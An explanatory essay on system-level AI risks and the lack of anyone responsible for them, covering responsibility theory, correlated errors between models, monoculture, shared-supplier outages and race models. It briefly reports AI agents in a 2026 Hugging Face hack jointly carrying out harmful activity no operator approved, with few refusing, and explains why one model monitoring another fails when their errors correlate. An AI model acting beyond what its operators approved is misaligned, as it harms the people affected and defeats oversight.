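# Who is responsible for the safety of the global AI ecosystem as a whole

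## What a system-level AI risk is and how to tell whether anyone owns it

The global AI ecosystem consists of the companies that build AI models, the businesses and platforms that put those models into products, the people who use the products, and the governments that regulate or buy them. Most safety work covers one of these at a time. For example, a developer tests its model, a bank checks the software it bought, and a regulator inspects a firm. But some dangers come from how the parts combine, and a check on any one part can miss them.

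Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, works inside X, a social network under the same ownership. Users got Grok to make sexualised images of real people on a large scale without their consent. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, use the case to point out a gap between two kinds of assessment. AI providers tend to assess a model for a narrow set of dangers, while platforms assess how they moderate content and how that content affects people's rights. Both could do their assessments properly without either examining what happens when an image generator is combined with a recommendation system that reaches millions. Nothing in the case shows that xAI and X each did their own part well, but the gap would have remained even if they had.

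A system-level risk is a risk that comes from how many AI systems, firms, users and states interact, and that nobody can find or remove by examining one of them. The idea is older than AI. Economists who study banking have long separated the breakdown of a whole system from the breakdown of its parts, which is why some bank supervisors now watch the sector as well as each bank. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, make the same point about software agents: good behaviour by every component does not always add up to good behaviour by the whole, so someone has to assess the whole. (The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" more narrowly, for certain large-scale risks of the most capable general-purpose models.)

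### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues went through definitions from finance, nuclear safety and complexity science and drew out four criteria:

- **Scale:** the harm reaches a large part of a system.
- **Collective harm:** the damage is more than the sum of what individuals suffer, because an institution or a shared resource stops working.
- **Irreversibility:** the damage may be hard or impossible to undo.
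- **Complexity:** connections between the parts let a local failure spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

Hacker and colleagues apply these criteria to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. ChatGPT once wrongly linked a Norwegian man to child murder. This seriously harmed him, but they would not call the harm systemic as long as such cases stay exceptional. Plausible falsehoods would count as systemic when produced in bulk, because they reach a great many people and pass into other applications that run on the same model. They also wear down trust in evidence that courts and voters share, and correcting one falsehood does not restore that trust.

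The criteria are not quantitative. The paper applies them to discrimination at scale, hallucinations and environmental damage, and classifies all three as systemic. Only isolated incidents fail the test. The criteria are therefore reasonably good for telling a local accident from a system-level risk, but of little use for ranking system-level risks.

The same paper sorts these risks by where they arise. At the level of a *single model*, the risk arises because many users depend on one system. If a leading language model is biased, the bias turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation all at once. Researchers call it a monoculture when many users rely on the same model, or on models so alike that they make the same mistakes. A good tester could find the bias in the model itself, but the risk is still system-level because testing the model doesn't show how many offices rely on it or whether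 any of them has a fallback.

*Several models* can produce a correlated failure, in which systems fail at the same time or in the same way because they share a cause. For example, financial institutions might use different trading models with similar training data or a similar design. Each model could pass its own validation, but when the market came under stress, the models would react alike and their combined selling would make the swing worse.

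Grok on X and Microsoft's chatbot in the Bing search engine both belong to the level of *model and platform*. Bing's reach can lead many people to believe a model's error. The last level is *model and institution*. Hacker and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, in which software learns from biased historical records and the police send officers where it recommends, which reinforces the old pattern.

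The danger of a race falls outside these levels. In a race, each developer or state takes fewer precautions because it expects to lose if it slows down alone, and this can happen before anyone deploys a model. The danger still fits the definition, because an inspector who closely examines one racing company may find only a sensible response to its rivals.

Checking each part more strictly may not solve the problem either. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that firms adapt to whatever a rule measures. They redesign a product to stay under a threshold or pass the risk to downstream customers, so compliance rises while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz reasons from the general theory of complex systems, so how often this happens with AI remains an open question.

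### Why nobody has to answer

Scholars have used at least three terms for the disappearance of responsibility, and people often treat them as if they meant the same thing.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the *problem of many hands*, which is that so many officials contribute in different ways to what a government does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual answers are to blame the person at the top or to blame everyone collectively. Thompson thought both distort what responsibility means, and preferred to judge each person's responsibility by their own part.

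Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, sets out two tests of individual responsibility. The causal test is whether the outcome would have happened but for the person's act or omission. The volitional test is whether the person could have done otherwise, or acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Applied strictly, the causal test excuses too many people. Anyone in a large organisation can say "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", and it will often be true. But if this excuses one person, it excuses everyone else who can say the same, and a harm that fifty people contributed to ends up with no one responsible. Thompson therefore loosens the test so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other act been enough to bring about the result. The looser test covers many more people, but their individual responsibility still doesn't account for the whole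 harm, because a disaster such as a big oil spill is far worse than all the individual failings put together.

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) disputes that conclusion. It argues that philosophers have been too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility, and that these shortfalls come mainly from the method of analysis. That may be right, but a better way of dividing blame after a harm is of limited help in preventing one, because prevention requires someone to have the job beforehand.

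*Organised irresponsibility* concerns whole institutions. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck observes that science, business and politics each have their own area of competence, but they jointly produce the great modern dangers. Every institution can show that it kept to its area, a result Beck calls "responsibility as impunity". His example is the global financial market, where no player is strong enough to redirect the flow of money, no country can seal itself off, and no world government exists to step in.

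Galantino (2022), in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, traces the phrase to the American sociologist C. Wright Mills and stresses its legal side. Courts look for an agent, so prosecution becomes nearly impossible when nobody can trace the damage to a single person or organisation. Finding a culprit can also cause problems. The trial over a fatal accident at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin in 2007 uncovered serious individual failings, but Galantino argues that naming the dangerous people excused everyone else and left people believing that a complex plant can be kept wholly under control.

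The writer Dan Davies coined the term *accountability sink* in his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In Salon's interview *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he describes it as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". To work, the mechanism has to stop the reactions of the people affected from reaching the system that affects them, according to a passage of the book in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*. A blog essay also titled *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a couple who, tired of quarrelling, agree to wash the dishes in alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it isn't their week.

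One example shows how the three concepts differ. Suppose six employers reject the same job applicant because they all screen with the same flawed model. Many hands describes the people behind the rejections, who gathered the data, trained the model, sold the screening tool and switched it on, none of whom did enough to carry the whole blame. Organised irresponsibility describes the institutions around them. An employment tribunal looks for an employer who discriminated and an AI regulator looks for a dangerous model, so neither looks for six matching rejections. The accountability sink is a fault in a single procedure, in which the applicant complains, a recruiter replies that the system has decided, and the complaint goes no further. A right of appeal to a human would fix that procedure, but the six employers would still depend on one model.

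### Why nobody acts beforehand

All this concerns blame after the event. People may also fail, for reasons of arithmetic, to act beforehand, even when everyone sees the danger and agrees on what to do about it.

Suppose ten firms rely on the same AI infrastructure, and a safeguard, such as a thorough test for a shared flaw, costs its buyer 3 and is worth 1 to each firm, including the buyer. If one firm buys it, the group as a whole gains 7 after the cost, but the buyer loses 2, so no firm buys it. The safeguard is a public good. Firms benefit from it whether or not they paid for it, so they supply too little of it.

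In general, if *n* firms each gain *b* from a safeguard that costs *c*, it goes unbought although it is worth having whenever

*b* < *c* < *n* × *b*.

In this example, the buyer's benefit is 1, the safeguard's cost is 3, and the total benefit to all firms is 10. Adding more firms raises the total benefit, but the buyer still loses 2. The safeguard therefore becomes more valuable as the ecosystem grows, but no more likely to be bought.

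A firm large enough to gain more than 3 from the safeguard will still buy it alone. Otherwise, several firms can share the cost. If four of them pay 0.75 each, each comes out 0.25 ahead, while the other six get the full benefit of 1 for free. With five payers the share falls to 0.6, but any of the five would do better by leaving, since the remaining four would still have reason to continue. If one of four payers leaves, the remaining three would each pay 1 to receive 1 and have no reason to continue, so the firm that left would lose the safeguard too. A deal among four can therefore hold if the firms can agree on which four pay, though each would rather be among the six that don't.

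The sum also leaves out everyone outside the ten firms. If the flaw could hurt millions of other people, the case for the safeguard becomes far stronger, but each firm's own calculation stays the same.

### Five questions about ownership

System-level AI risks lack what risk managers call a risk owner. The glossary of the International Association of Drilling Contractors, quoting a 2009 international standard, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk" (IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*). eSSIF-Lab's *Risk Owner*, from the glossary of a European digital-identity project, assigns the risks to an objective to whoever owns that objective, who can delegate the work of managing them but still owns them.

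Making whoever owns an objective responsible for the risks to it works well inside a company, where a board can assign objectives. A sales director, for example, owns the sales target and therefore the risk of missing it. The current international vocabulary, ISO's *Risk management* (2022), covers risks "faced by organizations", but the AI ecosystem isn't an organisation. No board has given anyone the objective of keeping it stable, so by default nobody owns the risk that it becomes unstable.

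The definition can still serve as a test, once its two nouns are taken apart. Authority is one condition. Accountability contains two more: a duty to answer for, and someone to answer to. Thompson's excuses supply the rest. An overseer can plead ignorance, so an owner needs information, and an overseer can plead pressure, so an owner needs an incentive to act, or at least freedom from strong incentives not to. That gives five questions to ask about any risk:

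1. **Duty:** whose job is it to deal with this risk as a whole?
2. **Information:** can they see it coming?
3. **Authority:** can they make others change what they do?
4. **Incentive:** do they have reason to act, or will acting cost them?
5. **Answerability:** who can call them to account if they fail?

The same person or body has to satisfy all five, because dividing them among different bodies recreates the problem of many hands. Thompson notes that the people who knew about an organisation's defects may have lacked the power to fix them, while those with the power may not have known.

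Offshore oil drilling, one of Thompson's examples, shows the effect of answering "no" to each condition. We can start with a regulator that meets all five conditions for the risk of a deep-water blowout, then remove them one at a time.

If the law tells the agency only to increase energy supplies, it has no duty to keep drilling safe, and an engineer who worries about hurried drilling can write a memo that nobody is required to read. Without information, inspectors check each well's paperwork but miss the pattern that crews under pressure to finish fast tend to cut corners on safety. Without authority, they see the pattern but can only recommend changes. Thompson thinks the real regulators did have this authority, because even if they had to allow deep-water drilling, they could have insisted that companies spend on safety in proportion to the risk. Without the incentive, officials who hope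 for a job in the industry ignore the problem. If nobody can hold them to account, those officials stay in their posts and their successors learn that they can do the same. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and one of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission.

Even if the answer is "no", a company with no duty to fix a shared flaw may do so out of decency or fear for its reputation. But safety then depends on someone volunteering, and the example of the ten firms shows why we shouldn't count on that.

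Thompson's remedy is to appoint overseers in advance whose specific task is to monitor an organisation's structure and change it where necessary. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame. But two of the conditions can conflict. The best knowledge of an organisation comes from years inside it and from friends who still work there, so an overseer who knows more may also depend more on the people being overseen.

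With AI, even outsiders with no such ties have little evidence to work from, because there is little research on how individually safe systems behave together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, found 163 that engaged seriously with both fields or with the tensions between them, and sorted the contents of those 163 into 15 themes. The rarest theme, found in six papers, was that individual safety does not establish collective safety. It includes collusion between AI systems, correlated failures and failures of coordination.

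That count covers only a narrow group of papers, and safety researchers have written more on the subject without reference to ethics. A language model also coded the papers by theme, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not compare its themes with an independent reading. Still, coding errors can't easily explain such wide gaps between themes. About three quarters of the 163 papers discussed what counts as evidence that a system is safe, while roughly one in seven discussed races between developers or states.

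## Correlated failures: when many AI systems go wrong together

Correlated failure is the easiest system-level risk to quantify. Suppose a company has one AI model write software and a second model check it, and each gets 1% of cases wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only one case in 10,000, so the second model catches nearly all of the first model's mistakes. It catches far fewer if the two models tend to get the same cases wrong.

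### What a second model is worth

When two systems each fail with probability *p*, and their failures have a correlation of *r*, the probability that both fail is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the probability that both systems fail by coincidence, and the second is the extra probability from what they have in common. A correlation of 0 means the failures are independent, and a correlation of 1 means the systems always fail together. If each system fails 1% of the time (*p*) and the correlation (*r*) is 0.6, both fail about 0.6% of the time, sixty times as often as independent systems would.

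Dividing the formula by *p* gives the share of the first model's errors that the second model also gets wrong. For two models that are each wrong 1% of the time, the results are:

| Correlation | Both models wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.26% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 60% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two models' errors makes joint failure eleven times as likely as if the errors were independent. Correlation also limits the benefit of better models. If both models halve their error rates, joint failures fall by three quarters when the errors are independent, but only by about half when the correlation stays at 0.6.

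A second model is still useful at 0.6, since it catches four errors in ten. But safety planners who multiply the two error rates will conclude that only one case in 10,000 will slip through, and may give the system work that would be far too risky at the actual rate of one in 165. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), having one language model check another's output is now a default method of AI oversight, and several research proposals for supervising very capable models also rely on it.

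### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed existing answers from hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guesses would match a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

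The 60% leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, so it is not the *r* of the formula. It matters for checks that compare answers, because when two wrong models agree, the error looks like confirmation, whereas someone may notice a disagreement. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since different models can pick the same tempting wrong option, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. When they used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because shared mistakes were marked as correct. The overrating was especially large for models from the same company.

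*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* comes closer to measuring *r*. Fifteen models judged the same fixed claims, and the errors of two models had a correlation of about 0.25. The correlation may be higher when one model judges text that another has written, which is the usual arrangement at companies. Reading each model's internal activity instead of its written verdict reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the internal readings were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts.

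Forecasting produces much higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

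These figures overstate how alike the models are, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, the Metaculus crowd had a much lower average squared error on these questions (0.084, against 0.161 for the best model), so the models' shared error can't all have been bad luck. The crowd did have an advantage, since it could update its forecasts as news came in.

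If we take the average correlation of 0.77 at face value, asking more models helps very little. Averaging *k* forecasters with correlation *r* reduces error only as much as averaging *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of models would be equivalent to more than 1.3.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, by comparing the crowd's forecasts before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 on 179 questions that were open at both times. The forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but they had also moved towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the truth, the remaining movement towards the models was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak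 evidence that errors don't spread. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and people with less practice may be more inclined to copy a chatbot.

The models may instead have learned human biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's bias already varied by topic in much the same way as the models' bias. But this comparison covers only five topics.

### Why models share mistakes

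Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that systems built from the same components will tend to fail the same people. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that two models shared more wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size.

The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors matched, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. This makes it less likely that progress will solve the problem, since buyers want the most accurate models. Company names are also a poor guide to whether models fail independently. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

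Shared training data can be enough on its own to cause correlated failures, as Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual but well-qualified group, and several firms train hiring models on the same 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody from the group, in which case every firm's model may reject the group's members, however many models the firms train. Getting that chance below 1% would take about 4,600 records. If the fault comes from randomness in the training process instead, training again on the same data can help, because another run may get the case right. The proof covers yes-or-no classifiers in general and doesn't establish how much of the overlap in errors between today's language models comes from their data.

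A buyer who wants models with different weaknesses needs a way to find them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a method that needs neither access to a model's internals nor a list of correct answers. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together, adjusting for the responses' length and the characters in them. Responses that compress well together have a similar structure.

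Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after controlling for the models' ability and the meaning of their responses. These pairs failed on the same question less often, and when both failed, they were less likely to give the same wrong answer. The association was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. When groups of five models voted on each answer, the groups chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. This is a reduction of about a tenth, much smaller than independent errors would produce. Tieman and Markou think the association is modest partly because models from 20 providers have become so alike that little diversity is left to exploit.

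### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own judgement and there is no accident or unusual shock. The prospect of fewer mistakes may therefore not be a good enough reason for buyers to accept shared ones.

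An example simpler than their model shows how. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is any good, and a coin toss decides which firm picks first. Each firm's own interviewers rank the candidates correctly half the time and in random order otherwise. Both firms can also buy the same algorithm, which ranks them correctly 70% of the time and in random order otherwise. Each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is then:

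| | Firm B uses its interviewers | Firm B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A uses its interviewers** | A 45.8%, B 45.8% | A 40.8%, B 54.2% |
| **Firm A uses the algorithm** | A 54.2%, B 40.8% | A 45%, B 45% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it, and each ends up with 45% instead of 45.8%. When the firms use separate interviewers, the firm that picks second assesses the candidates afresh, but when they share the algorithm, it works down the same list, including any mistake in it. The best arrangement would be for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its interviewers, which gives a 95% chance that one of them hires the good candidate, but neither firm wants to go without the algorithm.

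The loss in this example is small, and it may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the maximum loss in one kind of hiring market when firms follow shared advice in their own interest, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of other kinds of market.

Kim and colleagues ran simulations with real résumés and job descriptions. Among the arrangements in which firms used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random mix, but their greater accuracy made up for the lost diversity.

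The simulations look worse for rejected applicants. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different language models to choose, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably wrong for the job, but applying to many firms helped them far less than it would have under random selection.

### Many financial agents on one model

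Accidents make a monoculture more dangerous. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses many AI agents (programs that take actions such as making payments) that all run on the same underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names.

In their main example, each agent has small mishaps of its own, which cause an average loss of 0.15. In 3% of periods the shared model also fails, perhaps because of a bad update or an attack that works on every copy, which adds a loss of 1 for every agent. The average loss is therefore 0.18. Financial supervisors worry more about bad periods, so Nagaraj and Lee calculate the average loss in the worst 5% of periods.

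With enough agents, the separate mishaps average out to 0.15 in every period. The worst 5% of periods then consist of the 3% in which the shared model fails and another 2% that are ordinary. The average loss across them is 3/5 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75, about four times the overall average. More generally, if a shared failure costs each agent *M* and happens with probability *s*, the average loss in the worst fraction *w* of periods approaches

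*M* × *s*/*w* + the average cost of separate mishaps,

provided that *s* is no larger than *w*. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more of them, each with its own owner and its own checks, leaves the shared risk where it was.

Adding different models helps, but slowly. If half the agents ran on a second model that failed independently, the 0.75 would drop only to about 0.66, because shared failures would be half as large but almost twice as frequent. With ten independent models, it would be about 0.32. The studies of shared mistakes suggest that ten fully independent models would be hard to find.

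Agents that share tools or read one another's output can also pass on a fault. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. If the average is two, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing the agents into four sealed-off groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to 20% of all agents, but an attacker who gets into all four groups can still reach 80%. The divisions also don't protect against a failure of the shared model, because every group uses it.

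Using different models may not be enough to prevent correlated failures either. If agents follow one another more closely in a crisis, their losses rise together even when they share no model. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the average loss is 0.17 overall and 0.29 in the worst 5% of periods.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the shared risk, and that the only way to reduce it is to limit dependence on any single model in advance. For irreversible harm, this follows largely from their assumption that a reviewer always arrives too late to stop the action. But a bank that holds large payments for an hour before releasing them gives a reviewer time to stop some of them. Their numbers are also illustrative, and they describe estimating real ones as the central open problem.

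Something like the shared failure they describe has already happened outside finance. In the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hundreds of agents worked together on harmful activity that no operator had approved. Tieman and Markou note that few of the agents refused.

### Different products, same supplier

Systems that make different mistakes can still fail at the same time if they depend on the same supplier. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, a student prize essay on AI and correlated risk, cites an estimate that this cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion. The affected organisations were in different industries and had little in common except one security program.

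Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power to a large part of the internet, had an outage from 11.48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2.20 pm the next day, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). InfoQ (2025) reported that the cause was a hidden flaw in the automated system that manages the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Programs could no longer find the database, and other AWS services that relied on it also failed. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack and Snapchat among the affected customers. Because the flaw was inside AWS, these customers could not have found it by testing their own products better.

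It is less clear why ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems within a few hours on 3 September 2026. Anthropic began investigating faults in Claude at 13.26 UTC. By the times in Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), Grok's users started reporting trouble about 20 minutes later, and ChatGPT's problems began about an hour after that. Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had identified the cause but did not publish it, and that OpenAI's status history gave none. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether this was coincidence or a hidden shared dependency. Another possibility is that people who couldn't use one service overloaded the next. Outsiders can't tell which it was without a proper incident report from each company.

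Single-provider outages have become more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the company Ookla counted the days when user complaints about a service exceeded ten times their usual level. Across four AI services, the count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so most of the increase comes from problems at one provider rather than failures across the sector. Some of the increase may also reflect growth in the number of users, because Ookla used a single baseline for the whole period.

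Shared mistakes and shared suppliers need different remedies. A hospital that keeps a second AI provider on standby is protected against an outage at the first, as long as the two don't rent the same data centre, but the second provider's model may still misread the same scans. A hospital that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers no longer depends on the provider's servers, but its copy has the same flaws as everyone else's.

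### What concentration is good for

A fault in a widely used model needs only one repair. If 50 hospitals use the same model and one of them finds that it misreads a type of scan, the developer can correct it for all 50. If each hospital had its own model, 50 teams would have to find and fix their own faults, many with fewer staff and less data than the developer. A large supplier can also respond quickly. Anthropic identified the cause of its September fault within 15 minutes, and AWS ended the original database problem in just under three hours.

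Customers can take a long time to recover even when a provider quickly repairs a fault at the source. AWS's customers had connection problems until the following afternoon. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but many of its customers had to repair their computers by hand. Providers can also spread a fault to every customer through the same channel they use to send repairs, as CrowdStrike did. Somebody also has to notice a fault before it can be repaired, which is harder when all the models that might have given different answers make the same mistake.

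Some applicants also do better when employers share a model. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the offers went to the same people, who could choose the job they liked best. Being unable to apply widely was also less of a disadvantage. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model.

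Aiming for as much diversity among AI models as possible would be a mistake. In some uses, a good shared model with a tested fallback will be safer than a dozen mediocre ones. In others, such as payments, the harm from a simultaneous failure could outweigh the benefit of the shared model's extra accuracy. Somebody has to choose between shared and varied models for the whole group of users.

### Nobody has the job of keeping the models diverse

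No one is close to having that job, judging by the five ownership questions. Each buyer has a duty to choose a model that works for its own purposes, and each developer looks after its own model, but neither has a duty to consider how many buyers have chosen the same model. Bank supervisors do a similar job for banks, using stress tests and closer supervision of the most important firms, but their remit covers only one part of the AI ecosystem.

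Information is the easiest condition to meet. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already hold the data needed to track shared errors, and Tieman and Markou's method needs only the models' responses. But neither method shows who uses the models. To know how many banks or hospitals would fail together, someone would also need a list of which organisations rely on which models and data centres, and which of those organisations have a working fallback.

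Buyers also have no authority to make each other choose different models. A developer could turn customers away once too many depended on it, but it would give up revenue to reduce a risk that falls mostly on others.

A firm has good reason to keep a fallback for its own outages, and Hatmi's simulation suggests that spreading AI systems across vendors and parts of an organisation would cut a firm's worst losses by about 15%. But a firm has much less reason to pick a less accurate main model to make the sector more varied. In Nagaraj and Lee's analysis, firms that can infect one another spend too little on prevention, for the same reason that none of the ten firms would buy the safeguard.

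There is also no one to hold to account afterwards. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but, as Kim and colleagues observe, there is hardly any research on several firms sharing the same algorithm. The six employers that turned down the same applicant in the earlier example could each pass such an audit.

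## Competitive races: when nobody can afford to slow down alone

Each AI developer decides how long to test its models and how soon to start on the next one. If its rivals will rush regardless, a developer that takes extra care may lose the lead without making the world much safer. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging this pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their employers' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone held back.

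The ten firms that wouldn't buy a shared safeguard had a similar problem, but each could lose at most the price of the safeguard. A developer that slows down may also lose the lead to a less careful rival.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced the problem to a short mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

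1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
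5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.2. The team behind could catch up by giving up a fifth of full precautions. Enmity is 0.5, so each team values a rival's success half as much as its own.

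If the leader takes every precaution, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.8. That gives it an expected payoff of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it lets the leader win, so it cuts its precautions. The leader can win again by cutting its own precautions slightly, and the two teams keep responding to each other's cuts until the leader's safety level reaches 0.4. To win from there, the second team would have to go down to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. It would get the same expected payoff by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so it has nothing to gain from another cut.

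The leader therefore wins, but with a 60% chance of causing a disaster. If both teams had taken every precaution, the same team would have won with no risk. The leader's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4, and the second team's from 0.5 to 0.2.

In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is

lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Halving the lead to 0.1 raises the risk of disaster to 80%, while a lead of 0.5 lets the leader be completely safe.

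### More rivals, more hostility, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when capabilities are random. They compared three situations: no team knows any capabilities (even its own), each team knows only its own, and every team knows everyone's. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

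| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Capability, safety and enmity have no agreed units, so whether a factor raises or lowers the risk matters more than the exact percentages. More hostility never lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, because low safety harms a team only if it wins, and a team with four rivals usually loses. The exception is when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field.

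More surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know where they stand. A team without this information can't tell whether cutting corners would decide the race, while a leader that sees a rival just behind knows that it would. But information can also give teams less reason to cut corners when it reveals a wide gap between them. If skill matters little and hostility is low, it is safer for every team to have full information than for each to know only about itself.

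This is an awkward result for anyone who wants AI developers to be more open. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach any agreement. The practical answer may be to share some kinds of information and withhold others. For example, an inspector could confirm that a company is following its safety procedures without telling its competitors how far ahead it is.

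### When safety research makes a race worse

In this model, a team's safety level depends only on how much speed it is willing to give up. But researchers can also make a technology safer at a given speed. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that this can backfire in a race between states through risk compensation, where a state responds to a safer technology by using a more dangerous version of it.

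In a made-up example, a state can deploy either a cautious or a powerful version of a new weapon. The cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and, if it doesn't, a 40% chance of beating the state's rival. The powerful version has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and, if it doesn't, a 70% chance of winning. A disaster counts as a loss of 1 and defeat as 0.5. The expected loss is 0.335 for the cautious version and 0.405 for the powerful one, so the state deploys the cautious version.

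Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk from 30% to 20%. Its expected loss falls to 0.32, so the state switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 20%. The research would make the world safer than it was at the start only if it brought the powerful version's risk below 5%.

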